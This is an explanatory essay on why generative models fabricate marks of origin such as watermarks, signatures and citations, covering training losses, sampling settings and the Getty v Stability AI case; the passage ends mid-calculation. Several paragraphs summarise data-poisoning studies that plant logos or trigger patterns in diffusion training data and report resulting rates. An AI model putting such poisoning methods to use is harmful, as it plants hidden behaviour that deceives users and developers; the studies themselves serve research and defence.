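# Why Generative Models Fabricate Watermarks, Bylines, Citations and Other Signs of Origin

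## What makes a mark of origin genuine, copied or fabricated

A generative model is a computer program trained on a large collection of examples to produce new text, images, sound or video. Its output often includes marks of origin, such as watermarks, signatures, bylines and references to scholarly papers, and some of these marks are false. For example, a picture may carry the logo of a photo agency that didn't produce it, or a reference may cite a paper that doesn't exist.

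*Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2026) gives an example from marketing, where companies use RFM analysis to sort customers by how recently and how often they bought and how much they spent. When Niimi asked OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1 for recent papers on the method, it returned one by Chitturi, Raghunathan, Sciandra and Sikora, "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making", with a journal, a year, a volume and page numbers. The reference is correctly formatted and parts of it are real, but no such paper exists. Chitturi and Raghunathan are real researchers who published together in 2007 on a different subject, though the reference gets both their initials wrong. The journal is real too, and the title opens like that of a 2005 paper by Fader, Hardie and Lee. The rest of the title and the numbers are made up.

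### How the models produce text and pictures

A generative model is a network of simple calculations whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. The weights start out random. During training, software repeatedly runs examples through the network and adjusts the weights so that the output fits the examples a little better each time. The High Court of Justice described this process for Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025). The judge noted that the finished model does not store its training data, although the data indirectly control much of what it does. The trained model approximates a probability distribution, in which some outputs are more likely than others. When a user supplies a prompt, usually a written request, the model draws an output at random, with likelier outputs coming up more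 often. This random draw, called sampling, is why the same prompt can give different results.

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next; the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The title in the false marketing reference begins with the same four words as the real one by Fader, Hardie and Lee, "RFM and CLV: Using". The real title continues with "iso-value curves for customer base analysis", but GPT-4.1 continued with "Customer Data". Either phrase would suit a marketing paper, and unless a developer has connected the model to a search tool, nothing in the procedure checks the result against a library catalogue.

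Most image generators of the past few years are diffusion models, which Nasr, Hayes, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, describe as "nothing more than image denoisers". During training the software takes a clean picture *x*, mixes it with random noise *ε*, and gives the network the mixture

√*a* · *x* + √(1 − *a*) · *ε*

where *a* runs from 1 (the clean picture) down to 0 (pure noise). The network has to predict the noise, and training reduces the squared error of that prediction. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise, removes a little of what the network predicts to be noise, and repeats this until an image remains. The prompt steers every step. Developers call this conditioning: the model receives extra information, and its output then depends on it.

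A language model generates text one token at a time, while a diffusion model refines the whole image at once, including any logos or faces. Neither has a separate step for marks of origin.

### What a mark is worth as evidence

A provenance signal is a mark that shows where something came from, such as a signature, a byline, a credit line or a visible watermark (a logo or text over an image that shows who owns it). An authority signal is a mark that gives readers a reason to trust something, such as a citation, an official seal or a professional licence number.

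These marks inform because their origin causes them. A photo agency's website lays the agency's logo over its preview pictures (Getty Images supplies a clean version only to customers who license the picture), so the logo is there because the picture is the agency's. A scholar who cites a paper has normally had the paper, or at least its catalogue entry, in view. The reader reasons backwards, from the mark to its cause. How far that reasoning carries depends on how often the mark turns up without the cause, and a likelihood ratio expresses this:

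likelihood ratio = P(mark given the claimed origin) ÷ P(mark given any other origin)

If a mark is equally likely to appear whether or not the claimed origin is true, it provides no evidence of that origin. If it is 1,000 times as likely to appear when the claim is true as when it is false, it multiplies the odds in favour of the claim by 1,000.

An invented example shows how sensitive the ratio is. Suppose a million pictures circulate online, 1,000 of them come from one agency, and 95% of those carry its logo. Of the other 999,000, one in 100,000 carries the logo because somebody pasted it on. Now suppose an image generator comes into use, makes half of those other pictures, and puts the agency's logo on one in every 500 of them.

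| Invented figures | Before the generator | With the generator |
|---|---|---|
| Agency pictures with the logo | 950 | 950 |
| Other pictures with the logo | about 10 | about 1,004 |
| Likelihood ratio | about 95,000 | about 945 |
| Chance that a picture with the logo is the agency's | 99% | 49% |

The generator wrongly puts the logo on only 0.2% of its pictures, but the ratio still falls a hundredfold because genuine marks were rare to begin with and the generator makes many pictures. Readers can now infer much less from the agency's logo, even though the agency hasn't changed how it uses it.

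The philosopher Don Fallis made the same argument about deepfakes, realistic videos that show people doing things they never did. In *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes*, Fallis (2020) uses Brian Skyrms's account of how signals carry information to conclude that deepfakes reduce the information in videos in general, including authentic ones. He compares deepfakes to harmless king snakes, some species of which have the colouring of the venomous coral snake. As Harris (2022) explains in *Real Fakes*, the colouring is a good warning only to the extent that venomous snakes are more likely to have it than harmless ones, and every mimic in the area narrows that gap.

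Atencia-Linares and Artiga (2022), in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, grant that deepfakes may produce more false positives but hold that the threat might still be negligible. With the invented figures, the harm falls mainly on readers who have only the mark to go on. A reader who came across the marked picture at random would be 49% sure that it was the agency's. A reader whose other evidence already made the agency's authorship an even bet would still be 99.9% sure after seeing the logo, since a ratio of 945 is strong evidence by most standards.

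Two refinements from Harris also apply to generated marks. First, fakes do damage only if they convince people, and that depends on the audience. A snake specialist can separate species that a novice cannot, and a picture editor may spot a smeared logo that most readers would accept. Second, it is unsettled whether the damage comes from the fakes in circulation or from the mere ability to make them. Harris gives the example of a currency that is easy to counterfeit. Its notes deserve little trust even if hardly anyone has yet printed false ones. On that view, the right-hand column of the table understates the problem because it counts only the marks the generator has produced.

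### A test for single marks

The likelihood ratio describes a population of marks. Classifying a single mark requires asking whether the mark would have been different if its origin had been different.

The question comes from the philosophy of perception, where Lewis (1980), in *Veridical Hallucination and Prosthetic Vision*, asks what separates seeing from a hallucination that happens to match the scene. In one of his cases, a blind man has electrodes in his brain and a light meter on his head. Whenever the surroundings are bright enough, the meter switches on the electrodes, and the man has an experience of a certain landscape. One day he faces a landscape like that. The scene causes an experience that matches it, but he does not see it, because any other scene of the same brightness would have caused the same experience. Lewis calls the match "a lucky accident". Seeing requires that different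 scenes would have produced correspondingly different experiences.

An image generator that adds one agency's logo to anything resembling a press photograph works like the light meter. The logo is triggered by how the picture looks, and who made the picture has no effect on whether the logo appears.

Lewis's test helps distinguish genuine, copied and fabricated marks of origin. A mark is genuine if the origin it names put it there, so an item from elsewhere would have carried a different mark or none. A mark is copied if a person or model reproduced it along with an existing item; if that item had come from a different source, the copy would show that source's mark. A fabricated mark is a signal of provenance or authority in a model's output that did not result from any real link to the origin it names, so it would be the same even if the item had come from elsewhere.

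The test varies the origin of the individual picture, and it is easy to misapply by varying the history of the training data instead. A generator that stamps an agency's logo on new pictures does depend on the agency in some sense, since it would never have produced the logo if the agency had not put it on thousands of photographs in the training data. But the logo does not change with the origin of the picture it appears on.

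A fabricated signal can therefore be correct. If a model dates every paper in a young field to 2021, some of the dates will be right, but those are no more based on the papers than the wrong ones. A genuine mark can also be weak evidence if imitations surround it. Whether a mark is genuine is a separate question from how far a reader can rely on marks of its type. Lewis makes a similar distinction with an artificial eye that has a loose wire. The wearer sees whenever the wire touches its contact, however rarely that happens.

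### Hard cases

**A memorised photograph with its watermark.** Memorisation is a model's reproduction of a specific item or pattern that appeared repeatedly in its training data. When Nasr and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion with the name Ann Graham Lotz, it generated a near-duplicate of a training photograph of her. The typical difference between matching pixels was 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. They did not count the model's recognisable pictures of Barack Obama as memorised, because the example they checked was at least 0.3 from every training image. If the photograph of Lotz had carried an agency's watermark and the model had reproduced that too, the watermark would be copied, because the output would show a different agency's name if that agency had taken the photograph. The watermark would correctly identify who took the picture, but it would mislead anyone who took it as a sign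 that the agency had issued this particular file.

A model can memorise a watermark separately from the images that carry it. The technical experts in the High Court of Justice case agreed that a model trained on a watermark that appeared in only a single, much-duplicated image would memorise the whole image, and that a model able to produce the watermark by itself had probably trained on many different pictures bearing it. If the model then places this watermark on a new scene, the shape of the logo comes from memory but the claim of origin is fabricated.

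**Some citations give a real paper the wrong authors.** *Self-Supervised Learning: Generative or Contrastive* is a survey by Liu and six co-authors. In Niimi's experiment, GPT-4.1 gave the title correctly but credited the survey to Zhou, Li, Wu, Yu and Yi, in a journal that did not publish it. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing-education research, found the same pattern in published references. One has a real title and the correct venue, but every author is wrong. Another names prominent scholars in the field who did not write the paper and published nothing together that year.

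The test gives no single answer for such a reference, so it has to be applied to each field separately. The title is copied, since a survey with another title would have left that title in the training data instead. The list of authors is fabricated. The usual terms allow for such mixtures. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) separates references to papers that do not exist from references to real papers with corrupted details, which can be called "invented references" and "corrupted references". Separating the two requires a convention, because invented references often contain real parts. Niimi's rule is to match by title, which makes the RFM reference an invented one, even though it contains four words, two surnames and a journal taken from real sources.

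**A byline the user asked for.** A user asks a chatbot for a news article "by" a named reporter, and the chatbot puts the reporter's name at the top. The byline fails the test because the name depends on the request and not on who wrote the article. The same byline would be genuine if the user were the reporter and wanted her own name on a draft from her own notes, because a different reporter would have asked for a different name.

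In December 2022, users of Lensa, an app that used Stable Diffusion to turn selfies into painted portraits, noticed illegible scribbles where a signature would go. The designer Lauryn Ipsum called them the "mangled remains" of a signature and saw them as traces of an artist whose work the app had taken. Smithsonian Magazine's *Is Popular A.I. Photo App Lensa Stealing From Artists?* said that the scribbles did not come from any one artist, and that the model had learned that paintings often have scribbled text in a lower corner. Lensa gave much the same explanation, which Sarah Cascone of Artnet News summed up as "fake letters that mimic" a signature.

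That is the company's own account, and a matching signature in the training data would be evidence against it. But the classification hardly depends on whether one is found. An illegible scrawl identifies nobody, so at most it indicates that some painter finished this picture and signed it. No painter did, so the mark is fabricated. If the letters had spelled the name of a real artist who never painted the portrait, the mark would still be fabricated and would do more harm.

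### Lying, forgery and factual error

Fabrication, as defined here, requires only that a certain causal link is missing. The marketing reference is therefore fabricated whatever went on inside GPT-4.1, and establishing this doesn't require deciding whether a language model has beliefs or intentions. Calling the reference a lie would require showing that the model believed one thing and asserted another in order to deceive.

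Forgery involves intent, and the intent is the user's. Someone who has a model put a rival's name on an article, or an agency's logo on a staged photograph, chose the false mark and used the model as a tool. Readers are just as misled, but the remedy is rules about what users may request, and counting these cases as fabrications would attribute a person's choice to the model. In a forgery the user supplies the false content, while in a fabrication the model does. Niimi asked for real references, and GPT-4.1 made up the nonexistent paper.

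An ordinary factual error, such as a wrong date for a battle, is a mistake about the subject. A fabricated signal is a mistake about the grounds for believing a claim about the subject, and either mistake can occur without the other. An article may give the right date for the battle but cite a history book that does not exist. A reader who checks only the date will find nothing wrong, and may then trust the same invented book for the next claim.

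## Why training reproduces the mark without the origin

Models fabricate marks of origin as an ordinary result of how they learn. The argument for this has three premises:

1. Training rewards a model for output that resembles its training data.
2. In the data, marks occur together with certain kinds of content: agency logos with press photographs, references with scholarly prose.
3. Nothing in the training loss (the number that training tries to make small) depends on whether a mark on a new output would be true of that output.

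If all three hold, a model that fits its data well will put marks on new output about as often as they appeared in the data, and in similar places, regardless of who or what made that output.

### What the two losses measure

For language models the standard loss is cross-entropy, which Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, write as

L(p̂) = E<sub>x∼p</sub> [ −log p̂(x) ]

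Here *x* is a text, *p* is the distribution that the training texts come from, p̂(*x*) is the probability the model gives to the text, and E is an average over texts drawn from *p*. Because a language model works token by token, p̂(*x*) is a product of token probabilities, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

−log p̂(x) = −log p̂(w₁) − log p̂(w₂ | w₁) − … − log p̂(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

where *w*₁ to *w*ₙ are the tokens and the bar means "given". A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.99 adds only 0.01 to the loss, while one to which it gave 0.01 adds 4.6.

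For diffusion models, Pan, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*, give the loss as

E<sub>x,c,ε,t</sub> [ ‖ε<sub>θ</sub>(x<sub>t</sub>, c, t) − ε‖² ]

As in the earlier formula, *x* is the clean picture and *ε* is the noise. The caption is *c*, the step *t* sets the amount of noise, and *x*<sub>t</sub> is the noisy mixture. A network with weights *θ* produces *ε*<sub>θ</sub>, its estimate of the noise. The squared double bars denote the sum of the squared differences between the estimate and the true noise.

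Neither formula has a variable for where a text or picture came from. A caption may name an agency, but the loss still measures only how well the network predicts the noise given that caption. An error in predicting the noise over a logo raises the loss as much as an equal error anywhere else in the picture.

Models also reproduce marks that nobody added on purpose. *Intriguing properties of synthetic images* (2023) describes diffusion models trained on bedroom pictures that had all gone through JPEG compression, which leaves a faint grid. The models added the grid to their own pictures. In a camera file, the grid is evidence that somebody saved the picture as a JPEG, but the generated pictures had never been saved that way. When the same kinds of model were trained on pictures in which the grid was barely visible, their output did not show it.

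A generative model reproduces a mark only if it can learn the mark as a pattern. In *Artificial Fingerprinting for Generative Models* (2020), invisible fingerprints that a neural network had embedded in the training images reappeared in all the generated images, but messages hidden with conventional techniques did not carry over at all.

### A watermark on half the news photos

Suppose that half of the training images captioned "news photo" carry a watermark, and that nothing else in the picture predicts which ones do. Let *q* be the probability that the model gives to a watermark on such a photo. If the cross-entropy loss scores that one choice, its average is

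−½ log q − ½ log(1 − q)

| Model's watermark probability *q* | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.31 |
| 0.10 | 1.20 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.90 | 1.20 |

The loss is lowest when the model draws the watermark exactly half the time. A model that almost never drew it would mislead fewer readers, but it has the highest loss in the table. If a perfect sampler generated 1,000 news photos, about 500 would have the watermark, and every one of those marks would be fabricated.

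A diffusion model has no separate watermark probability to adjust, but the result is the same. While a picture is still mostly noise, it could become either a marked or an unmarked photo, and the prediction with the smallest squared error is an average of the two, with a faint logo. As the model removes the noise, the picture becomes clearly marked or unmarked. If half of the training photos are marked and the model's predictions are exact, half of the random starting points lead to a watermarked photo.

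Kalai and colleagues give a more general reason to expect the rates to match. Suppose we multiply the probabilities of any group of outputs by a common factor and rescale the rest so the total stays at one. The slope of the loss under this change equals the gap between the group's share of the model's output and its share of the data. If there is a gap, a small rescaling would lower the loss, so training tends to close it. They apply this to outputs above a certain probability, but the calculation is the same for outputs that carry a mark. The argument covers pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The rates can diverge in post-training, where developers adjust the model with other objectives such as human ratings.

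Real models come close to this when the feature is simple. *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trained a diffusion model on handwritten digits coloured red or green. The share of red ranged from 20% for one digit to 80% for another. Under plain sampling, the shares in the generated digits differed from those in the training data by about 2 percentage points.

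Logos are harder to reproduce. Jang, Choi and colleagues (*Silent Branding Attack*, 2025) blended made-up logos into training pictures, left the captions unchanged, and further trained the image generator SDXL on the pictures. When 25%, 50% and 100% of the pictures had logos, an automatic detector found the logos in 10.5%, 25.6% and 45.0% of newly generated images. The detection rate rose with the share of training pictures that had logos, but stayed at roughly half that share. One likely reason is that SDXL had already learned from a huge number of pictures without these logos, and 20 passes through a set of 3,000 didn't fully override that earlier training. The detector may also have missed small or distorted logos.

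In the same study, the logo appeared far more often when it was paired with a particular kind of content. When Jang and colleagues put it only on pictures of backpacks, altering 5% of the training pictures made it appear in 48.5% of the test images. *Hey That's Mine Imperceptible Watermarks are Preserved in Diffusion Generated Outputs (2023)* reports a similar pattern for hidden watermarks. Watermarks placed on one class of training images reappeared in generated images of that class, though much more faintly when only some of the training images in that class had carried them.

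Jang and colleagues also trained a second model on images generated by the first, and it produced the logo too, even though the logos in its training data were already fabricated.

### Form and filling

A watermark is the same on every picture, but only part of a reference repeats across the training data. Millions of training examples share the layout, with a surname, initials, a year in brackets, a title, a journal and numbers in a set order. The particular combination of authors, title, volume and identifier belongs to one paper and may appear in only a handful of documents.

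The cross-entropy loss treats both as tokens to predict, and the model learns to predict the part with many examples well. Each of the following invented figures is the probability that the model chooses correctly, given that everything before that choice was correct.

| Part of the reference | Probability of the correct choice |
|---|---|
| 20 tokens of layout | 0.995 each |
| First author | 0.3 |
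| Other authors | 0.4 |
| Year | 0.5 |
| Title | 0.2 |
| Volume | 0.3 |
| Pages | 0.1 |

The layout is perfect with probability 0.995²⁰, or about 90%. The details are all right with probability 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.1, or about 0.04%. So the model produces a fully correct reference only about once in 3,000 attempts. None of the guesses is absurd, and a model that recalled an author correctly 30% of the time would be doing rather well. But because the probabilities multiply, at least one detail is almost certain to be wrong, and a reader who judges by layout won't notice.

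Kalai and colleagues show the same split in a much shorter answer. They asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday as a day and a month, but only if it knew. In three attempts it gave "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01". All three follow the requested format, but they are wrong because his birthday is in autumn. Kalai and colleagues call birthdays arbitrary facts because no pattern in other people's birthdays helps to predict a particular person's. For such facts that appear only once in the training data, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) proves a lower bound on a pretrained model's error rate.

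Other marks fall between the two extremes. An agency's logo barely varies from image to image, so a model can draw it legibly and reproduce a real company's name. Painters' signatures share a form but differ in their letters, which fits the illegible scribbles on Lensa's portraits.

### Overfitting is not the cause

Reducing overfitting would not stop a model from producing these marks. A model overfits when it learns the peculiarities of its training examples, and developers usually test for this by measuring its performance on examples they held back from training. In the news photo case, half of the held-back photos also carry the watermark. A model that left it out would therefore score worse on them, and a model that generalised perfectly would draw it half the time.

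Strict overfitting would produce copies of whole training pictures, but models can also produce marks without copying. Pan and colleagues pasted a small black-and-white square onto photos of various objects other than garbage trucks and changed their captions to "A photo of a garbage truck". After training Stable Diffusion on these photos, they prompted it for 1,000 images of garbage trucks. In 54% of the results, it drew the wrong object with the square, as expected from the false captions. Another 19.4% showed garbage trucks with the square, although no photo of a real garbage truck in the training data had carried it. The model had separated the square from the objects beneath it and associated it with the caption.

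An older experiment with classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories, supports the same conclusion. *Distributional Generalization* (2020) trained a classifier on pictures in which 30% of cats were labelled "object" and the rest "animal". The classifier then labelled about 30% of new cats as objects, but handled other animals almost normally. This shows that the rate of a label can carry over to pictures the classifier has never seen. It is weaker evidence against the overfitting explanation, because the classifier had fitted its training labels exactly, including the wrong ones.

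For references, though, the objection is partly right. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model matching the true distribution of error-free text would make no errors, although it would need an impossible amount of training data. Such a model would cite only papers that exist, since a model can learn which papers exist from more data. A perfect image model would still put the agency's logo on pictures it generated, and the logo would always be false because the agency didn't take those pictures.

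### Learning that some sources deserve less trust

A model would need some grasp of sources before it could work out that its own output has none and leave the marks off. Pretraining makes that grasp difficult to acquire. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of media literacy for language models, points out that developers usually train on a mass of documents without data on where each came from. A model therefore has to learn about sources mainly from style.

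Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) ran the most careful test of whether such learning happens, in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They replaced the names of famous people with random strings, so that Cleopatra might become "xyz", and trained Pythia, an open language model with 2.8 billion weights, on two kinds of text. Some texts were questions and answers about the strings, such as what xyz did for a living, and others were definitions stating whom a string stood for. Each definition opened with one of two tags. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the questions and answers, and those with the other never did. The tags were also random strings, so the model could learn which one to rely on only from this pattern of agreement.

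The researchers then trained the model on definitions of new strings, this time without any questions. When tested, the model answered in line with the new definitions more often if those definitions carried the reliable tag. A source's past reliability had changed how much the model learned from that source's later statements, although nobody had designed the training to do this.

The effect was small, however, and first became noticeable in models with about a billion weights. The model also absorbed some of what the unreliable source said. In the first stage, a false definition left its answers slightly worse than no definition at all. For reasons still unexplained, when the test asked directly for the person behind a string, definitions with a tag the model had never seen before worked better than those with the unreliable tag or even the reliable one. In the main set-up, Krasheninnikov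 and colleagues could not tell from the network's internal values, as it answered a question, which tag had introduced the string. This suggests that the model was not using a stored record of the source. The data were artificial throughout, and it is still unknown whether the effect occurs in ordinary pretraining.

The experiment's training loss was practically identical for reliable and unreliable definitions, which matters more for marks of origin than the main result does. The model had learned to reproduce the false statements as well as the true ones, and treated them differently only when using them to answer questions about something else. A model with a much stronger sense of reliability could therefore still produce the marks. If it had learned which journals are careless, it would predict careless references more accurately and would produce them when writing in the style of such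 a journal.

Later work suggests that models still weigh sources in the prompt crudely. All the models in *The SMeL Test* were far from perfect, though larger models, longer reasoning and better post-training helped somewhat. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave versions of two open models, Gemma and Qwen, four-option multiple-choice questions, along with an answer from a "predictor" whose accuracy the prompt stated. A predictor with 25% accuracy is no better than chance, and one with 0% accuracy is always wrong, so its answer can be ruled out. Both models still moved substantially towards the predictor's answer at either accuracy, and they moved more when the stated accuracy was 1% than when it was 5%. A November 2026 survey, *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, lists which source to follow when sources conflict as the first of its unresolved questions.

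All of these experiments concern other people's statements. To omit a false mark, a model would also have to apply what it learned to its own output, and pretraining gives it almost no opportunity to do so. People and organisations produced nearly all of the training examples, and many of them were entitled to the marks they used. Post-training can change this because developers can score the model's own answers, including on whether the references in them exist.

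### When sampling raises the rate

The argument so far assumes that a model samples directly from the distribution it has learned, but most systems don't. Text generators often sharpen the distribution with a setting called temperature, *T*. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to one. At *T* = 1 nothing changes, and as *T* approaches 0 the probability of choosing the most likely token approaches one.

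Sharpening can make a mark more or less common, depending on the alternatives. Suppose 40% of articles in the training data end with the same credit line. If the other 60% all end in one other way, a temperature of 0.5 lowers the credit line's share to 31%. If the other 60% end in twelve different ways, at 5% each, the same temperature raises it to 84%, and near zero it appears on every article. Sharpening therefore tends to favor identical marks, because unmarked content is usually more varied. It can also make a false reference more persistent. With enough sharpening, a model will return a wrong title every time if that title is slightly more likely than the right one.

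The effect ranges from slight to extreme. *B-score* (2025) tested how OpenAI's GPT-4o picks a digit. At temperature 0 it always gave its most likely answer, and at 1.5, the highest temperature tested, it still chose 7 about 40% of the time. In *Who Gets Unmasked?* (2026), by contrast, the share of one Qwen model's stories that had a female protagonist rose only from 78.6% at temperature 1 to 81.7% when the software always took the most likely token. The preceding text limits how much sharpening can change a choice.

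Image generators have a comparable setting called guidance, which strengthens the influence of the prompt. Kim and colleagues found that the 2-point gap between their generated coloured digits and the training data widened as guidance increased. Digits that were redder than the collection as a whole became even redder, and the less red ones lost red. Guidance should likewise increase the frequency of a watermark that is common on news photos and rare elsewhere. Pan and colleagues' results fit this. By their formula, if the ten kinds of object were equally common, about 47% of the training images captioned as garbage trucks carried the black-and-white square, compared with 73.4% of the outputs at a fairly strong guidance setting. Stronger guidance increased the excess, though it mattered less than the number of training images they had altered.

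Sampling settings can also make a feature appear less often in a model's output than in its training data. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) kept a trained model fixed and varied only how they sampled from it. With weak guidance and few denoising steps, a feature associated with a certain kind of picture appeared less often than in the training set, and with strong guidance it appeared more often. In Stable Diffusion's portraits of lawyers, changing only the number of steps moved the dominant gender's share between 94.9% and 98.7%. A mark's frequency in the data is therefore only a rough guide to its frequency in a particular product's output.

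## Watermarks and signatures in images, video and text

The fullest record of a commercial image generator adding false watermarks comes from Getty Images' lawsuit against Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. Getty sued after the generator began drawing its logo, and that of its stock-picture site iStock, on new images. The trade mark claim depended partly on how and when the logos appeared, so the High Court of Justice heard technical experts from both sides, compared several versions of the model and examined Stability's internal messages.

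Getty's websites place a grey translucent banner with the company's name across every preview picture, and on photographs the photographer's name appears beneath it. Stable Diffusion learned from images and captions scraped from the open web, including some Getty previews with the banner on them.

### How the logo comes loose from the photograph

Professor Farid, the expert for Getty, and Professor Brox, the expert for Stability, agreed on most of the mechanism. Stable Diffusion generates what looks like a Getty watermark because it was trained on images that had one. The chance of a watermark depends at least on how often it occurs in the training data and on the user's prompt. It appears frequently with some prompts and hardly ever with others.

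They also agreed that the watermark must have appeared on many different pictures. In a memorised photograph, the scene, caption and watermark all recur together. When the watermark recurs across thousands of different scenes, it is the only part that stays the same, so the model can learn it as a separate pattern.

How many repetitions this takes is unknown. The experts cited work by Carlini in which models memorised pictures that appeared between 200 and 3,000 times in the training data, but they could not say whether the same range applies to watermarks. They expected a watermark to be harder to find than a memorised photograph, because someone looking for a photograph can try its original caption, whereas a watermark appeared in training with many different captions.

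The High Court of Justice described generated marks ranging from a "splodge", through heavily distorted words, to close likenesses of the real logos. One likely reason for the distortion is that the banner is translucent. The picture underneath shows through, so the same logo has different pixels in different training images.

### Which prompts brought out which logo

Getty's solicitors and Farid tested seven versions of Stable Diffusion. They used captions from Getty's websites, ChatGPT's rewordings of them, and prompts that a Getty witness, Ms Varty, made up. The table shows the number of marked images from these experiments that Getty relied on in court.

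| Version | Getty captions | Reworded captions | "News photo" | "Vector art" | Other made-up prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1.2 | 5 | 9 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| v1.3 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| v1.4 | 7 | 9 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| v2.0 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| v2.1 | 9 | 9 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| SD XL and v1.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Getty collected these images as examples and did not sample outputs to measure rates, so a row with more images does not show that the version was more prone to producing watermarks.

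The table still gives some evidence about what triggers the watermark. On most versions of the model, the reworded captions produced it as often as the originals did. Brox had expected this, reasoning that the concepts in a prompt matter more than its exact words. If the model had simply stored Getty's photographs under their captions, rewording the captions should have made the watermark rarer.

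The "other" column comes from prompts that imitated Getty's house style, with a subject, an event, a date and a place. One described "Fred Smith of Brittingham Hotspur" celebrating a win over Arsenal. The player and the club are made up, so no agency could have photographed the scene.

The logo depended on the type of picture. In versions 1.2 to 1.4, the iStock logo appeared only with prompts that included "vector art", a style of digital illustration built from lines and shapes. All the other examples had Getty's logo. This matches what the two companies offer. iStock's library includes vector illustrations, and Getty's sites hold many news photographs, which is how Brox explained the effect of "news photo". The model had learned which company's name goes with which kind of picture, and it put that name on pictures neither company had handled.

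Ordinary users had noticed the same thing, which matters because one "vector art" example per version would be thin evidence by itself. In August 2022 a user asked for vector art of a factory with carbon-capture equipment. Of the four images, one clearly had the iStock logo and another seemed to. A notice sent to Stability's chief executive the following month warned that any prompt with "vector art" would "very frequently" produce the logo. In October another user told Getty that well over half of the images from one prompt had the iStock mark.

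Watermarks also appeared without trigger phrases. Version 2.1 drew a Getty watermark for "photo of two girls hugging" and another for a Japanese temple garden with cherry blossom. The user who posted the garden example reported something like Getty's grey stamp on half of the images. Brox accepted that these prompts had none of the features he had said would make a watermark more likely. A model evidently picks up finer associations from millions of captions than anyone can list in advance.

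### What filtering the training data changed

Stability's engineers tried to prevent generated watermarks by filtering watermarked images out of the training data. There is no sign of a filter in the early training of version 1.1. For version 1.2, they used software that estimated how likely each training image was to have a watermark, and kept only images with an estimate below 50%. Versions 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4 still produced images with watermarks.

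A threshold of 50% lets through many watermarked images. If the estimates are accurate, about 40 of every 100 images with an estimate of 40% have a watermark, and the filter keeps all 100. Brox could not say how strict the threshold was in practice or how many watermarked images passed the filter.

Even a good filter can leave enough marked images for a model to learn the pattern. Suppose a collection of a billion images includes 10 million with one agency's banner, and a filter removes 95% of them. That leaves 500,000, or 0.05% of the original collection. If all 500,000 are among 5 million remaining news photos, one news photo in ten still has the banner. A model that fits this data will draw the banner on about a tenth of its news photos and almost never on anything else.

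Version 1.2 was also at a disadvantage because its training resumed from version 1.1, whose weights had already adjusted to unfiltered pictures. Leaving watermarks out of later training stops teaching the model to draw them, but it may take a long time to lose what it has already learned.

In July 2022, shortly before the first public release, a Stability prompt engineer reported in an internal message that perhaps one of every 20 to 25 architectural renders (4% to 5%) had a watermark. In February 2023, a colleague wrote in another internal message that a model in training still produced clearly visible watermarks, adding "It's in half of the data so I think that's expected". The judge inferred that about half of the images intended for the next model had a watermark.

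Five weeks later, another member of staff compared two unreleased versions of SD XL, the model then in development. The alpha version was "making a watermark every other generation", while the beta had yet to produce one. Minimizing the loss function should make a model reproduce watermarks about as often as they appear in its training data, so the alpha's rate is consistent with the earlier report that half of the training images had watermarks. This is weak evidence, because both figures are impressions from chat messages and there is no confirmation that the alpha was trained on the data the earlier message described.

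Between the messages about the data and those about the beta, Stability had been "dewatermarking" the training set. In early March, a test version had put Getty's watermark on a comic-book illustration of a steampunk musician. Someone on the team called it a fluke, since they had already removed Getty's images, and blamed "people copying Getty images to Pinterest". If that is right, blocking an agency's own websites is not enough to keep its watermarks out of the training data, because copies of its previews turn up elsewhere. Staff also complained that a test version kept adding random furniture to pictures, and one of them thought this was "somehow related to the 'watermark killer'", which the judge took to be some kind of filter or added function.

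Watermarks were much harder to produce with the released models than with the early ones. Farid's team made 2,600 attempts with SD XL and version 1.6, using prompts designed to produce a watermark, and got none. Getty's experiments for another part of its case produced four, including a distorted watermark on an SD XL image of the actor Donald Glover. The other three were on version 1.6 images of the Gabba, a stadium in Brisbane. One of the Gabba prompts ended with the words "Getty Images stock photo".

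The High Court of Justice concluded that filtering had solved the problem for ordinary users of these two models. The judge found it striking that people had complained on Reddit about earlier versions but not about these. Getty replied that users throw away spoiled images without telling anyone. The judge agreed that they generally do, but did not think this could make up for the missing evidence.

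This is good evidence that the training data cause the watermarks, but it is not a controlled experiment. SD XL differed from its predecessors in more than its filter, and nobody trained the same model with and without the watermarked pictures.

### Why neither side could give a probability

Getty ran its experiments to find watermarks. Ms Varty testified that she would keep using a prompt that produced ugly or absurd images as long as it also produced watermarks. Both experts treated the results as proof that watermarks could occur, and agreed that Getty's prompts probably made them seem more common than they were.

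Stability's experiment came closer to measuring a rate. It used 1,000 prompts chosen at random from DiffusionDB, a public collection of images and prompts from users of versions 1.1 to 1.4, to generate 4,000 images with each of four models. None of the images had a watermark, even those from version 1.4, which had produced 22 of Getty's examples. The experts thought this test probably understated the rate, because people who make art seem to be over-represented in DiffusionDB, and these users ask for fewer of the kinds of pictures on which the models tend to put a news agency's logo.

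A result of zero still sets an upper limit. If each image independently has a chance *p* of a watermark, the probability of seeing none in 4,000 images is

(1 − *p*)⁴⁰⁰⁰

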